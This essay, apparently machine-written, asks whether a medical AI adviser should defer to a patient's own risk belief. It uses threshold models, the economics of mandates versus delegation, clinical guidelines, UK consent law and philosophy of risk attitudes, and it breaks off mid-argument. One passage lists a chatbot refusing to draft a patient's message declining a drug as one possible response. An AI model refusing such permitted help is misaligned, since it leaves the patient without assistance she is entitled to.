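# Should a medical AI adviser defer to a patient's own risk judgement when it differs from the calculated risk?

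## A patient's belief, a calculated risk and the choice of treatment

A medical AI adviser is a computer system, now usually a chatbot built on a large language model, that answers people's questions about symptoms, tests and treatments. Much medical advice depends on a risk, such as the chance that a person will develop a disease in the next ten years. Doctors and statisticians have built tools that estimate these risks from a patient's age, history and test results. Patients also have beliefs about their own risk, which can differ greatly from the tool's estimate. An adviser that has both numbers must use one of them or find a rule for choosing between them.

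Ruth, an invented patient, is 58 and may develop a serious disease over the next ten years. With surveillance (A), she has regular check-ups and takes no drug. With aggressive treatment (B), she takes a drug that has tiresome side effects. The drug does not prevent the disease but makes it milder if it appears. A risk tool calculates her chance of the disease as 20%. Ruth thinks it is about 5%, because she feels well and her aunts lived into their nineties without the disease. Her doctor has recommended the drug, and she asks a chatbot to help her write a message turning it down.

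This case involves three different probabilities. The objective probability is the actual frequency of the disease among people with given characteristics, which may be unknown. The tool's 20% is a calculated risk, an estimate of that frequency. Ruth's 5% is a subjective probability, or risk belief, which is how likely she thinks she is to fall ill.

A calculated risk describes people who share the characteristics the tool uses, and every tool leaves some out. In *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, the economists Manski and Sheshinski (2023) give the example of the US National Cancer Institute's breast cancer tool. It uses eight attributes, including age, past biopsies and the number of first-degree relatives (mother, sisters, daughters) who have had the disease. It leaves out heavy drinking and cancer in more distant relatives, so two women with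 the same calculated risk can have different objective probabilities of breast cancer. What Ruth knows about her aunts may or may not add to what her tool takes into account.

### The threshold probability

To get from a probability to a treatment, one also needs to know how good or bad each outcome would be for the patient. Economists express this as a utility, a number that is higher for better outcomes. Suppose Ruth's utilities are these:

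| | Ruth stays healthy | Ruth falls ill |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance (A) | 100 | 50 |
| Aggressive treatment (B) | 98 | 68 |

The drug's side effects take away 2 points whether or not she falls ill. Illness takes away 50 points without the drug and 30 with it, so she ends at 68 if she takes the drug and falls ill.

The expected utility of a treatment is the average of its utilities, each weighted by its probability. If p is the chance of illness, then:

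- expected utility of A = 100(1 − p) + 50p = 100 − 50p
- expected utility of B = 98(1 − p) + 68p = 98 − 30p
- B's advantage over A = 20p − 2

The drug thus loses Ruth 2 points for certain in exchange for a chance p of saving 20. The two treatments are equally good when 20p = 2, so the threshold probability is 0.10. Ruth does better with the drug (B) only if her risk is above 10%. B is ahead by 2 points at the tool's estimate of 20%, while A is ahead by 1 point at Ruth's own estimate of 5%.

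Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, writes the general formula for treatments of this kind, which change how severe an illness is but not whether it occurs. Put u(healthy, A) for the utility of staying healthy under surveillance, and so on. The threshold is then

p* = [u(healthy, A) − u(healthy, B)] ÷ {[u(healthy, A) − u(healthy, B)] + [u(ill, B) − u(ill, A)]}

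or, for Ruth, 2/(2 + 18) = 0.10. The formula assumes that surveillance is better for those who stay healthy and aggressive treatment better for those who fall ill. Where the aggressive treatment always prevents the illness, Manski has a different denominator, the whole gap between being healthy and being ill under surveillance. With Ruth's numbers such a drug would have a threshold of 2/50, or 4%.

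Two physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, introduced the idea to medicine in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. They called a healthy patient's loss from treatment the cost, and an ill patient's gain from it the benefit. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates the threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + benefit/harm), which for Ruth is 1 ÷ (1 + 18/2), again 0.10. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing first, which produces two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats at once above the upper one, and tests in between.

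Doctors often follow the same logic without doing the calculation. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which a clinician may treat even when it is not very probable, with a suspicious lung lesion, where the clinician wants to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy. Guideline panels sometimes state a threshold explicitly. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres, recommends routine surveillance for women whose calculated five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is below 1.7%, and a more aggressive option for women above that. If the more aggressive option changes only how severe the cancer is, 1.7% is the right threshold only for a woman whose gain from that option if she gets cancer is about 58 times her loss from it if she does not.

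A wrong belief does harm only when it puts the patient on the wrong side of the threshold. If Ruth believed that her risk was 60% rather than the calculated 20%, she would still choose the drug. A patient who believes her risk is 9% when it is 11% chooses the wrong treatment, but she loses only 20 × 0.11 − 2 = 0.2 points. Economists call this loss regret, the difference in welfare between the best available choice and the one made. Ruth loses 2 points by refusing the drug if her objective probability is 20%, and 1 point by taking it if the probability is 5%.

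The model is simple. It assumes that the patient has one illness or none and that an effective treatment exists, as Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi note in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, a commentary on the 1975 article. They add that people have a poor grasp of probabilities and find utilities hard to measure, and that expected utility is easier to accept for decisions about populations than for decisions about one person. Djulbegovic and colleagues found that when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, as with a second blood clot, the classic formula counts the event twice, once as a probability and once as a utility. Ruth's case avoids this problem because her drug does not change the chance of disease.

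### Three reasons for the same refusal

Ruth refuses because of her belief about the risk. Given that belief and her utilities, she has chosen well, because she has maximised her subjective expected utility. The statistician Leonard Savage's decision theory gives no grounds for criticising her, since it requires only that a person's choices be consistent with one another and makes no reference to an objective probability. Manski and Sheshinski set a stricter standard. They reserve the term "complete rationality" for people who maximise expected utility at the objective probabilities, and they treat decisions made on mistaken beliefs as a form of bounded rationality. By their standard, whether Ruth has gone wrong depends on what her risk actually is.

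Ruth could also have accepted the 20% risk and still refused the drug, because she values the outcomes differently from most patients. Suppose the side effects would spoil the work she loves and lower her utility by 5 points, compared with 2 for most patients. Her utilities with the drug fall to 95 and 65, and its advantage becomes 20p − 5. Her threshold rises to 25%, so she is right to refuse the drug at a 20% risk. Djulbegovic and colleagues build this into the formula as a multiplier, so a patient who minds the harms of treatment two and a half times as much has a threshold two and a half times as high.

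The third possible reason is her risk attitude, meaning how much she minds uncertainty itself. A risk-neutral patient takes the average, as in the sums above. Others give extra weight to the worst outcome or the best. Suppose Ruth accepts the 20% and the original utilities but likes taking risks, and so gives staying healthy a weight of 0.95 instead of the 0.80 used in a plain average. Surveillance then comes to 97.5 and the drug to 96.5.

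| Ruth's reason | Chance of illness she believes | Cost of side effects to her | Weight she gives to illness | B's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: she accepts the drug | 20% | 2 | 0.20 | +2 |
| Risk belief | 5% | 2 | 0.05 | −1 |
| Values | 20% | 5 | 0.20 | −1 |
| Risk attitude | 20% | 2 | 0.05 | −1 |

The gambler refuses treatment in this example because the drug works like insurance. It narrows the gap between the good outcome and the bad one from 50 points to 30, so a cautious patient has more reason to take it. But a cautious patient may have more reason to refuse a treatment when its own effect is uncertain. The classic threshold covers only uncertainty about the illness, and *Threshold analysis* (2017) extends it to the risk that the treatment fails. If Ruth's 68 were an average over patients the drug helps a great deal and patients it does not help at all, a cautious Ruth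 might well refuse it.

In all three cases the doctor gets the same message and B falls short by the same 1 point, but the right response differs. If Ruth is mistaken about the risk, evidence could change her mind and leave her better off. If she minds the side effects more than most people do, she has made no mistake, and an adviser who talks her into the drug makes her worse off. The right response is disputed if the reason is her attitude to risk. On one view, her willingness to gamble is as much her own business as her taste in side effects. On another, her welfare is the plain average, and her willingness to gamble lowers it by 2 points. In this example, the doctor could identify the first case by asking Ruth how many of 100 women like her will get the disease. She would answer 5 if her belief is the reason and 20 otherwise. Records of patients' choices seldom contain such an answer,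 so beliefs and values are hard to tell apart in data.

### What an adviser can do

The chatbot's mildest option is to tell Ruth the 20% risk, the period it covers, the kind of people it describes and how uncertain it is. She then weighs it herself.

The adviser can go further and recommend the drug, but a recommendation depends on how good or bad the outcomes would be for Ruth as well as how likely they are. If the adviser hasn't asked her what the side effects would mean to her, it has relied on someone else's values.

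It can also influence her by how it presents the options. It might say that 80 women in 100 stay well, or that 20 fall ill. It might put the drug first, or make it the default by drafting an acceptance for her to send unless she objects. Behavioural economists call such methods nudges, and wording alone can have a large effect. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose very differently between two programmes against an epidemic depending on how the researchers described the results. Manski and Sheshinski do not dispute the finding, but they point out that every programme had the same expected result, 200 people alive and 400 dead. A risk-neutral person would lose nothing by choosing either. The experiment therefore shows that framing affects people's choices, but not whether it makes anyone worse off.

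The chatbot can be even more forceful and decline to help, for instance by refusing to draft Ruth's message. This causes her some trouble, but she can write it herself or ask another system.

Control over access is at the top of the scale. A doctor who refuses to prescribe a treatment has this control, and so does an insurer who refuses to pay for it. Clinical practice guidelines come close to it, though they are not law. Manski and Sheshinski call guideline recommendations "quasi-mandates" because an insurer may make payment depend on following them, and a clinician who has followed them has a defence against a malpractice claim. An AI system would have this kind of control if an insurer let it approve or refuse treatments, but a chatbot on Ruth's phone does not have it.

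### The developer as planner

A doctor who advises Ruth makes a decision about one patient, but the company that trains a chatbot decides how it will respond to the many people who write what Ruth wrote. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose, 22% to learn about treatments and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week, up from the 230 million that Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reported for January.

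Economists call anyone who sets a policy for many people at once a planner, and an AI developer is one. OpenAI works with hundreds of physicians who write realistic health scenarios and detailed criteria for a strong answer, which is close to what a guideline panel does. When the company changes the model, the advice changes for everyone who uses it. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 Instant, a new model given to all users of the free service, was better at recognising when a user may need urgent care and at explaining uncertainty.

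A developer can tailor its policy only to what it can observe about each person. Users can now connect their medical records to ChatGPT, but not everyone will want to. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 29% of people who use chatbots for health were extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information, while 26% were not too comfortable or not at all comfortable.

The developer mostly lacks the power to impose a treatment. OpenAI presents its service as a support for professional care and encourages users to discuss medical decisions with their own clinicians. Ruth can read the chatbot's answer and still refuse the drug. The economic theory of the subject mainly compares a mandate, under which everyone with the same observed characteristics gets the same treatment, with delegation, under which patients or their clinicians choose. Manski and Sheshinski leave nudges out of their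 analysis because they see no way to judge in the abstract whether a nudge makes people better off. Recommending, framing and declining to help all fall between a mandate and pure delegation, and they make up most of what a chatbot's developer can do.

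## When letting patients choose does better than choosing for them

For about two centuries, most economists held that a planner should not override people's choices for their own good. They followed John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *On Liberty* that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for compelling him. Research on how people err in their decisions reopened the question in the early 2000s. Sunstein (2026), in *Paternalism after behavioral economics*, divides those who have answered it since into supporters of mandates and bans, supporters of nudges, and antipaternalists.

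Manski and Sheshinski (June 2023, revised January 2026) argue that whether it is better to let people choose or to choose for them depends on how many need a treatment other than the standard one, how much they would gain from it, and how often people choose wrongly when left to themselves.

### The value of what patients know

The planner sees some of each patient's characteristics, such as age and test results, called the observed covariates x. Patients know x too, as well as private covariates z that the planner does not see. For breast cancer, z might include heavy drinking or an aunt's illness. A mandate can vary only with x, whereas patients who choose for themselves can use both x and z.

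Suppose 100 patients have the same x and Ruth's original utilities, so the drug (B) is worth 20p − 2 points more than surveillance (A) and the threshold is 10%. Eighty of them have a 5% risk of the disease and twenty have a 25% risk. An accurate tool that used only x would give every one of them the average risk, which is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%.

| | Share of patients | Risk | Utility of A | Utility of B | B's advantage |
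|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 80% | 5% | 97.5 | 96.5 | −1 |
| High-risk patients | 20% | 25% | 87.5 | 90.5 | +3 |
| Everyone | 100% | 9% | 95.5 | 95.3 | −0.2 |

If everyone must have the same treatment, surveillance is the better choice, with an average of 95.5 points. It suits the low-risk patients, but each high-risk patient would score 3 points higher on the drug. If the planner instead lets patients choose, and they know their own risks, the low-risk patients stay with surveillance, the high-risk patients take the drug, and the average rises to 96.1. The gain is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points per patient.

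In general, too, the gain from delegation is the share of patients who need the other treatment, multiplied by their average benefit from getting it. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2022), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, derived this formula for a different dispute, over whether risk tools should take account of a patient's race. Economists already knew that extra information can never hurt someone who uses it correctly, because she can always make the choice she would have made without it. The formula shows how much the information is worth. If no patient's private knowledge would change her best treatment, it is worth nothing, and delegation and the mandate do equally well.

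Both factors can be small in practice. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) estimated how much adding race and ethnicity to the other risk factors improves decisions about heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. The addition shifted many people's calculated risks considerably, but 98% of people got the same recommendation for heart disease either way, 97% for breast cancer and 95% for lung cancer. Most of the rest had risks near the threshold, where either choice is about as good. If the benefit of treating one person who needs it counts as 1, the heart disease tool was worth 388 per 10,000 people without race and ethnicity, and including them added about 2.

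A patient's private knowledge can cover many characteristics, so it may be worth more than this. The small gains also depend on a threshold at which patients are indifferent between having treatment and not having it. Coots and colleagues considered a hypothetical shortage in which only people with a heart disease risk above 12% could have statins, although many below that level would benefit. The people whose treatment changed were then far from indifferent, and the gain for Black patients rose to about 80 per 10,000. Gains could also be larger without a shortage if a guideline's threshold is far from the patient's own.

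### When patients choose wrongly

People who hold mistaken beliefs may pick the worse treatment. Manski and Sheshinski write q for the choice probability, the share of patients of a given kind who pick the treatment that is better for them. Suppose that q is the same for low-risk and high-risk patients. A share q of the high-risk patients take the drug, which adds 0.2 × 3 × q to the average. A share 1 − q of the low-risk patients take it needlessly, which subtracts 0.8 × 1 × (1 − q). Compared with surveillance for everyone:

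gain from delegation = 0.6q − 0.8(1 − q) = 1.4q − 0.8

Letting patients choose does better than choosing for them only when q, the share of patients who choose correctly, exceeds 0.8 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.57. If 90% choose correctly, letting them choose gains 0.46 points, and if half do, it loses 0.1 points.

The same comparison can be made using regret, which is the chance of a wrong choice multiplied by the loss it causes for each kind of patient, averaged over all patients. The mandate's regret is 0.6, because it gives every high-risk patient the wrong treatment. Delegation's regret is 1.4(1 − q), so delegation does better when this is less than 0.6. Whether patients err through fear, haste or bad arithmetic does not affect the calculation.

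The break-even point of 0.57 applies to this group, but Ruth is in a different one, since her tool gave her 20%. Suppose that three-quarters of the women with that reading have a 25% risk and a quarter have a 5% risk. The best mandate is now the drug. If every woman chose correctly, delegation would add only 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 points, while each high-risk woman who wrongly refuses loses 3. Delegation gains 2.5q − 2.25, so it does better than the mandate only if q exceeds 0.9. Ruth might be one of the women with a 5% risk, and right to refuse, even if letting every woman with a 20% reading choose would do worse than prescribing the drug to all of them.

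A single q also hides who is making the mistakes. In the original group of 100, a high-risk patient's mistake costs three times as much as a low-risk patient's, so the overall share of correct choices is a poor guide to welfare:

| Low-risk patients choosing correctly | High-risk patients choosing correctly | All patients choosing correctly | Gain over the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | +0.6 |
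| 75% | 100% | 80% | +0.4 |
| 100% | 0% | 80% | 0 |
| 20% | 100% | 36% | −0.04 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | −0.1 |

Four in five patients choose correctly in both the second and third rows. In the second row, the mistakes are needless prescriptions, which lose 1 point each, and delegation does well. In the third, everyone chooses surveillance, as under the mandate. In the fourth, barely a third of patients choose correctly, and delegation almost breaks even.

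### Choices that have nothing to do with need

Patients may also choose for reasons unrelated to their risk, such as a neighbour's experience or the habits of the local clinic. Manski and Sheshinski prove that the best mandate then does at least as well as delegation, whatever the mix of choices. If 30% of low-risk patients and 30% of high-risk patients take the drug, the average is 0.7 × 95.5 + 0.3 × 95.3 = 95.44, which is below the better mandate's 95.5. Any other percentage also gives a weighted average of the two mandates' results, which cannot be higher than the better one.

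Delegation can therefore do better than the mandate only if high-risk patients are more likely than low-risk patients to take the drug, and even that may not be enough. If q is 0.55, 55% of high-risk patients and 45% of low-risk patients take the drug, but the mandate still does better by 0.03 points.

Delegation can do better than a mandate even when only a minority of patients are well informed. Suppose that some patients always choose correctly and the rest choose at random. The informed patients average 96.1 points and the others 95.4, so delegation beats the mandate's 95.5 once more than one patient in seven is informed. If the uninformed all take the drug instead, more than one patient in four must be informed. If the uninformed all stay with surveillance, they do as well as under the mandate, so delegation does better as long as any high-risk patient is informed. Manski and Sheshinski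 point out that the same calculations apply if every patient is sometimes clear-headed and sometimes not.

### Why the size of a mistake does not settle its harm

Since a mistaken belief does harm only on the wrong side of the threshold, q is the share of patients whose belief lies on the same side as their objective probability. Three patients with Ruth's threshold of 10% illustrate this:

| Objective probability | Patient's belief | Size of the error | Treatment chosen | Points lost |
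|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60% | 35 percentage points | B (correct) | 0 |
| 9% | 11% | 2 percentage points | B (wrong) | 0.2 |
| 25% | 8% | 17 percentage points | A (wrong) | 3 |

The patient who believes her risk is 8% would lose the same 3 points if she believed it was 1%, because she would choose surveillance either way. Once a belief is on the wrong side of the threshold, the loss depends only on how far the objective probability is from that threshold.

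Every patient in a population can badly misjudge her risk without harm. If each patient in the group of 100 believed her risk was half what it is, the low-risk patients would put theirs at 2.5% and the high-risk patients at 12.5%. All of them would still choose correctly, so delegation would still produce the full gain of 0.6 points.

The size of an error does limit the harm it can do. Ruth chooses wrongly only if the threshold lies between her belief and the true risk, so if her belief is off by 2 percentage points, she can lose at most 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 points. Manski makes a similar observation about risk tools, which medical researchers often judge by their mean square error, the average of the squared gaps between estimates and true probabilities. A small mean square error is reassuring, but a large one does not show that the tool leads to bad treatment. In the table, the harmless belief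 of 60% has more than four times the squared error of the belief that loses Ruth 3 points. Similarly, surveys that report only how far patients' beliefs are from the calculated risk cannot show that large errors lead to bad choices.

### Guidelines and doctors

Manski and Sheshinski apply the model to clinical guidelines, treating the guideline as the mandate and the doctor as the person who may know more but may also be mistaken. They conclude that theory alone cannot settle whether doctors should follow guidelines, because guidelines leave out some of what doctors see and doctors may misjudge what they see.

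One group of economists and physicians has tried to settle this question for a single guideline, and its results show how hard that is. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, raises the risk of stroke fivefold. Warfarin, a drug that reduces clotting, prevents strokes but can cause life-threatening bleeds. The CHADS2 score, which doctors began using as a guideline in 2006, gives patients points for heart failure, high blood pressure, age, diabetes and previous stroke. It gives no explicit guidance on bleeding risk.

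*Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2020) compared doctors' decisions with estimates of warfarin's effects from eight randomised trials. It found that measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most departures from the guideline, and that stricter adherence could prevent 24% more strokes. This suggests that doctors' q was low and that something closer to a mandate would have been better.

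The same team (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues) came to a very different view in *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (2025), a later study of about 112,000 patients in the US health system for military veterans. The patients whom warfarin protects most from stroke also tended to have a higher risk of bleeding. The trials were too limited to show which patients suffer the extra bleeds that the drug causes, so the researchers tried two assumptions. If the extra bleeds are unrelated to the benefit, no doctor outperforms the score. If they are proportional to each patient's underlying bleeding risk, more than 90% of doctors outperform it, and following the guideline strictly can be worse than treating patients at random.

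So whether these prescriptions count as errors or as good judgement depends on which assumption is made. In the model's terms, a patient's bleeding risk is a private covariate that doctors seem to take into account but the score leaves out. A planner who measured q by how often doctors follow the guideline would be assuming that departures from it are errors. These studies concern doctors, who have training and test results that patients lack, so they do not show how well patients would choose.

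### The assumptions

The calculations so far assume only two treatments. Suppose Ruth could also have preventive surgery. An overestimate of her risk that is harmless when she is choosing between surveillance and the drug might now lead her to an operation she does not need. The planner could also remove one treatment and let patients choose between the other two. In a numerical example by Manski and Sheshinski, offering all three options does better than offering a particular pair when people judge the options poorly or very well, but worse when they judge them moderately well. We therefore can't assume that people who choose better should have more options.

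The model also assumes that the planner knows patients' utilities and that these do not vary with z, so private knowledge concerns only the risk. Manski and Sheshinski give the example of genes that affect the immune system, which may change a person's chance of illness without changing how bad the illness would be for her. The assumption is reasonable for genes but much less so for side effects. Suppose that every woman with a calculated risk of 20% really has that risk, but that side effects would take 5 points from 30% of them and 2 points from the rest. The drug is then worth −1 point to the 30% and 2 points to the others. Compared with surveillance, prescribing it to everyone is worth 1.1 points on average, and letting the women choose is worth 1.4 if they choose correctly. Delegation can therefore help even when patients know nothing about their risk that the tool has missed. A planner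 who assumed that side effects take 2 points from everyone would wrongly count the 30% who refuse as mistaken.

The model also puts no value on choosing for oneself. It assumes a treatment is worth the same to a patient whether she chose it or someone imposed it on her, which Mill would not have accepted. If making her own choice is worth v points to each patient, delegation is better when q exceeds (0.8 − v) ÷ 1.4. With v at 0.1, the break-even point falls from 0.57 to 0.5, and with v above 0.8, delegation is better however badly patients choose. For patients who find the decision a burden, v is negative and the break-even point rises. This adjustment leaves the size of v unknown, and some people would object to trading the value of choosing against health at all.

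Finally, one patient's treatment must not affect anyone else. Manski and colleagues consider this generally realistic for non-infectious diseases. The condition fails for vaccines, because a patient who correctly judges that she is better off without the injection may still pass the disease to others. It also fails when a treatment is scarce, because a patient with little need for it may deprive someone who needs it more. In such cases, letting even perfectly informed patients choose can lead to worse outcomes than a mandate.

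### When the planner can only advise

Much of the analysis still holds if a patient replaces the doctor and a chatbot replaces the guideline. The threshold, the loss from each wrong choice and the 0.6 points that perfect choosing would add stay the same. The choice probability has to be measured again because it now depends on patients' beliefs. The model also assumes that whoever chooses knows both x and z. A patient may know her aunts' medical histories but not what her biopsy result means for her risk, so she can't combine the two as the model requires.

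The larger change is that a chatbot's developer cannot impose surveillance on anyone. Suppose the chatbot recommends surveillance to all 100 patients, and half of them follow the advice whatever their own risk, while the others choose as before. This halves the gain or loss from delegation. If q is 0.8, the patients would have been 0.32 points better off without advice than under the mandate, and the advice cuts this gain to 0.16. If q is below 0.57, the advice helps.

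The outcome also depends on which patients follow the advice. Suppose half the patients know their own risk and choose correctly, while the other half choose at random. The patients as a group then do 0.25 points better when they choose for themselves than under the mandate.

| Who follows the advice to choose surveillance | Gain over the mandate |
|---|---|
| Nobody | +0.25 |
| Only the patients who would have tossed a coin | +0.30 |
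| Only the patients who know their own risk | −0.05 |
| Everybody | 0 |

Advice can do better than both a mandate and pure delegation if the people who defer to it are those who know least, but it can also do worse than both. The comparison of mandates with delegation doesn't show which is more likely, because it leaves out nudges such as advice.

An adviser can also inform patients without recommending anything, but this can have the same effect as a mandate. If the chatbot tells all 100 patients that their calculated risk is 9%, and they all adopt that number as their own belief, they will all choose surveillance, and the high-risk patients will lose the benefit of what they knew about themselves. Patients do better if they use the number as a starting point and adjust it for what the tool leaves out. The economist Robin Hanson asks in *A Model of Paternalism* why regulators who know more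 than consumers ban drugs, when they could label them "would have banned". A chatbot can only apply the label, but for consumers who trusted the label completely and acted on it, it would have the same effect as a ban.

Evidence from other fields suggests caution about judging advice by the average change in behaviour. The Living Library's *When Do Nudges Increase Welfare?* reproduces the abstract of a 2025 article by Allcott, Cohen, Morrison and Taubinsky, which reports that labels on cars and sugary drinks moved people towards apparently better choices in randomised experiments. In the economists' model, the labels may still have lowered welfare because they made people's errors more uneven. A chatbot that persuades more patients to take a drug could also lower welfare if it mostly persuades those who do not need it.

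The material used to build medical AI may push its advice towards the mandate. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI, reports that many medical language models are trained on clinical guidelines. One component of AMIE, Google's experimental medical system, searches only guidelines when it draws up treatment plans, and cites them in those plans. The AMEGA benchmark scores models on how closely they follow guidelines. Yet guidelines set general professional standards and do not describe the best treatment for a particular person. A system that follows them closely would give the high-risk patients in the example the same advice as everyone else, even if those patients reported a risk factor that the guideline omits.

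## The case for following the patient's own risk judgement

Comparing mandates with delegation measures their effects on patients' welfare. Many doctors, lawyers and philosophers have a different reason for letting Ruth refuse the drug. They think the decision is hers, even if she makes it badly, because the drug goes into her body. Their argument starts from the right to refuse treatment and extends to a patient's values and attitude to risk. Extending it to Ruth's belief that her risk is 5% takes a further step, which is the hardest to defend.

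### The right to refuse treatment

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires doctors to assume that a patient can decide for herself until someone establishes that she cannot. An unwise decision alone does not show that she cannot. The government describes a right to make "irrational or eccentric decisions" in its official notes to the Act. Mental Health Law Online's *King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C* (2015) describes a woman who refused dialysis that could have kept her alive, partly because she feared growing old, having fewer possessions and having lost "her sparkle". The judge accepted that her reasons would alarm and possibly horrify many people, but upheld her right to refuse.

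The law gives less weight to a patient's own judgement when the patient lacks information. *The Right to Choose* (1994), a law journal commentary, quotes the principle that a refusal stands whether the reasons for it are rational, irrational, unknown or non-existent. Yet in the 1992 case that established this principle, the judges overrode a young woman's refusal of a blood transfusion. Her mother, a Jehovah's Witness, had influenced her, and she may not have known that her life could depend on the blood.

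In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court set out what doctors must tell patients about risk. Mrs Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would become stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her because she expected that women who knew would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. The birth went wrong and the baby was harmed. The court ruled that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risk. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. The judges added that whether a risk is material depends on what the harm would do to the patient's life and what the alternatives are, as well as on the percentage.

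The judges also left it to the doctor to assess the risks, which takes medical expertise, and to the patient to decide which risks to run. In Ruth's case, the doctor is responsible for the 20% figure, and she decides whether she is willing to live with it. The judgment therefore supports following a patient's values much more than her beliefs about risk. A duty to inform her would have little point if her existing beliefs settled the matter. She may still decline to discuss the risks, and the doctor need not insist.

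A chatbot can disagree with Ruth without violating her right to refuse treatment, because that right protects her from force and a chatbot cannot force her to take anything. The General Medical Council's guidance, which the court quoted, lets doctors recommend an option as long as they do not press the patient to accept it.

### From values to attitudes towards risk

The philosopher Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, asks whose attitude to risk should count when a doctor chooses for a patient. He starts from the widely accepted view that doctors should defer to patients about how good or bad each outcome would be. He argues that a doctor who makes the choice can still respect the patient's autonomy by trying to choose as the patient would. Deferring also serves beneficence, the duty to promote the patient's well-being, whether well-being consists in getting what one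 prefers, as some philosophers think, or preferences are merely good evidence of what will benefit a person, as others think.

Makins argues that both grounds also cover attitudes to risk. A doctor who ignores how bold or cautious a patient is will often fail to choose as the patient would. Patients have preferences about the risks they run as well as about side effects, and he sees no reason to treat the two differently. The question matters in practice because, according to studies he cites, doctors' own risk attitudes affect their clinical decisions.

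He considers two objections. The first draws on the philosopher Lara Buchak, who describes a decision-maker by her probabilities, her utilities and a separate risk function. In the version of Ruth's case where she likes to gamble, the risk function turns an 80% chance of staying healthy into a weight of 0.95. Buchak regards this function as a person's way of fitting means to ends, rather than as a belief or a desire. If she is right, a doctor may have no more reason to copy it than to copy a patient's habit of listing pros and cons. The second objection is that some people dislike their own attitude to risk, as when a patient always plays safe but wishes she didn't.

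Makins answers both by limiting deference to the attitudes a patient endorses on reflection. Even if an attitude to risk is not a desire, a patient can have desires about it. A doctor should follow Ruth's taste for gambling if she stands by it, but not if she sees it the way a smoker trying to quit sees a craving. Makins also doubts Buchak's premise. As Weiss Goitiandia reports in *Should Doctors Take More Risks When Treating Risk-Seeking Patients*, he told her that if patients prefer some risky options to others, their risk attitudes seem to have something to do with what they want.

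The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published several replies to Makins. *What about the reasonableness of patients' risk attitudes* (2023) objects that he never defines well-being and overlooks the possibility that there is an objective measure of health, which could conflict with a patient's preferences. *Deference to patients' risk attitudes is contingent on medical norms* (2023) points out that a doctor must set out clinically reasonable options before she and the patient can choose among them. *Autonomy requires more curiosity less deference to risk*, written with mental health care in mind, recommends being curious about what patients want rather than deferring to their risk attitudes. Other critics argued that people seldom reflect on their attitude to risk, so the rule may recognise very few preferences as autonomous.

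*Higher-order desires, risk attitudes and respect for autonomy* distinguishes patients who endorse their attitude to risk from patients who wish they had a different one, and doubts that doctors should defer to the wish. This is a serious problem for Makins. Under his rule, a cautious patient who wishes she were bolder could get a riskier treatment than she would ever choose, and it is odd to call that respect for her autonomy.

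In his response, he acknowledged that theories tying well-being or autonomy closely to people's actual preferences have a familiar difficulty with preferences that seem obviously bad for the people who hold them. He also discussed how to find out what patients endorse. His original article had noted that financial planners already measure their clients' attitudes to risk. A chatbot could easily put similar questions to Ruth, but her answers might not be reliable. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) conclude in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* that hypothetical choices do not predict actual ones and that different methods of measurement give inconsistent results.

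### From attitudes to beliefs

Makins defends deference to values and risk attitudes on two grounds, which conflict when applied to beliefs. Ruth refuses the drug because she believes her risk is 5%, so a doctor trying to choose exactly as she would has to use that belief, whether or not it is true. The other ground, beneficence, counts against deferring to a mistaken belief. Ruth wants to stay well without side effects, and she prefers surveillance only because she thinks illness is unlikely. If her risk is really 20%, following that preference works against what she wants.

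Reflection can help a patient separate the attitudes she endorses from those she doesn't, but not her true beliefs from her false ones. She might say that she is too cautious and wishes she weren't, but she cannot sensibly say that she believes her risk is 5% when it is really 20%, because accepting the 20% means giving up the 5%. Every sincere belief therefore passes the test of endorsement, even if it is false. On reflection, Ruth would probably also endorse a more general wish to decide on good information.

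Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) provides the best theoretical support for following Ruth's belief. Savage proves that if a person's choices among acts with uncertain results meet certain conditions of consistency, they choose as if they had given each event a probability and each result a utility, and had maximised expected utility. On his account, rationality requires nothing more, so believing the risk is 5% can be as rational as believing it is 20%. This view has some appeal in medicine, because the tool's 20% describes a group and Ruth may know something about herself that the tool leaves out.

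Consistency still governs how she should respond to evidence. Suppose she formed her 5% belief before she saw the tool's reading. She thought there was a 90% chance that she was a low-risk woman, with a 3% risk, and a 10% chance that she was a high-risk woman, with a 23% risk. How far the reading should move her depends on how well she thinks the tool tells the two groups apart:

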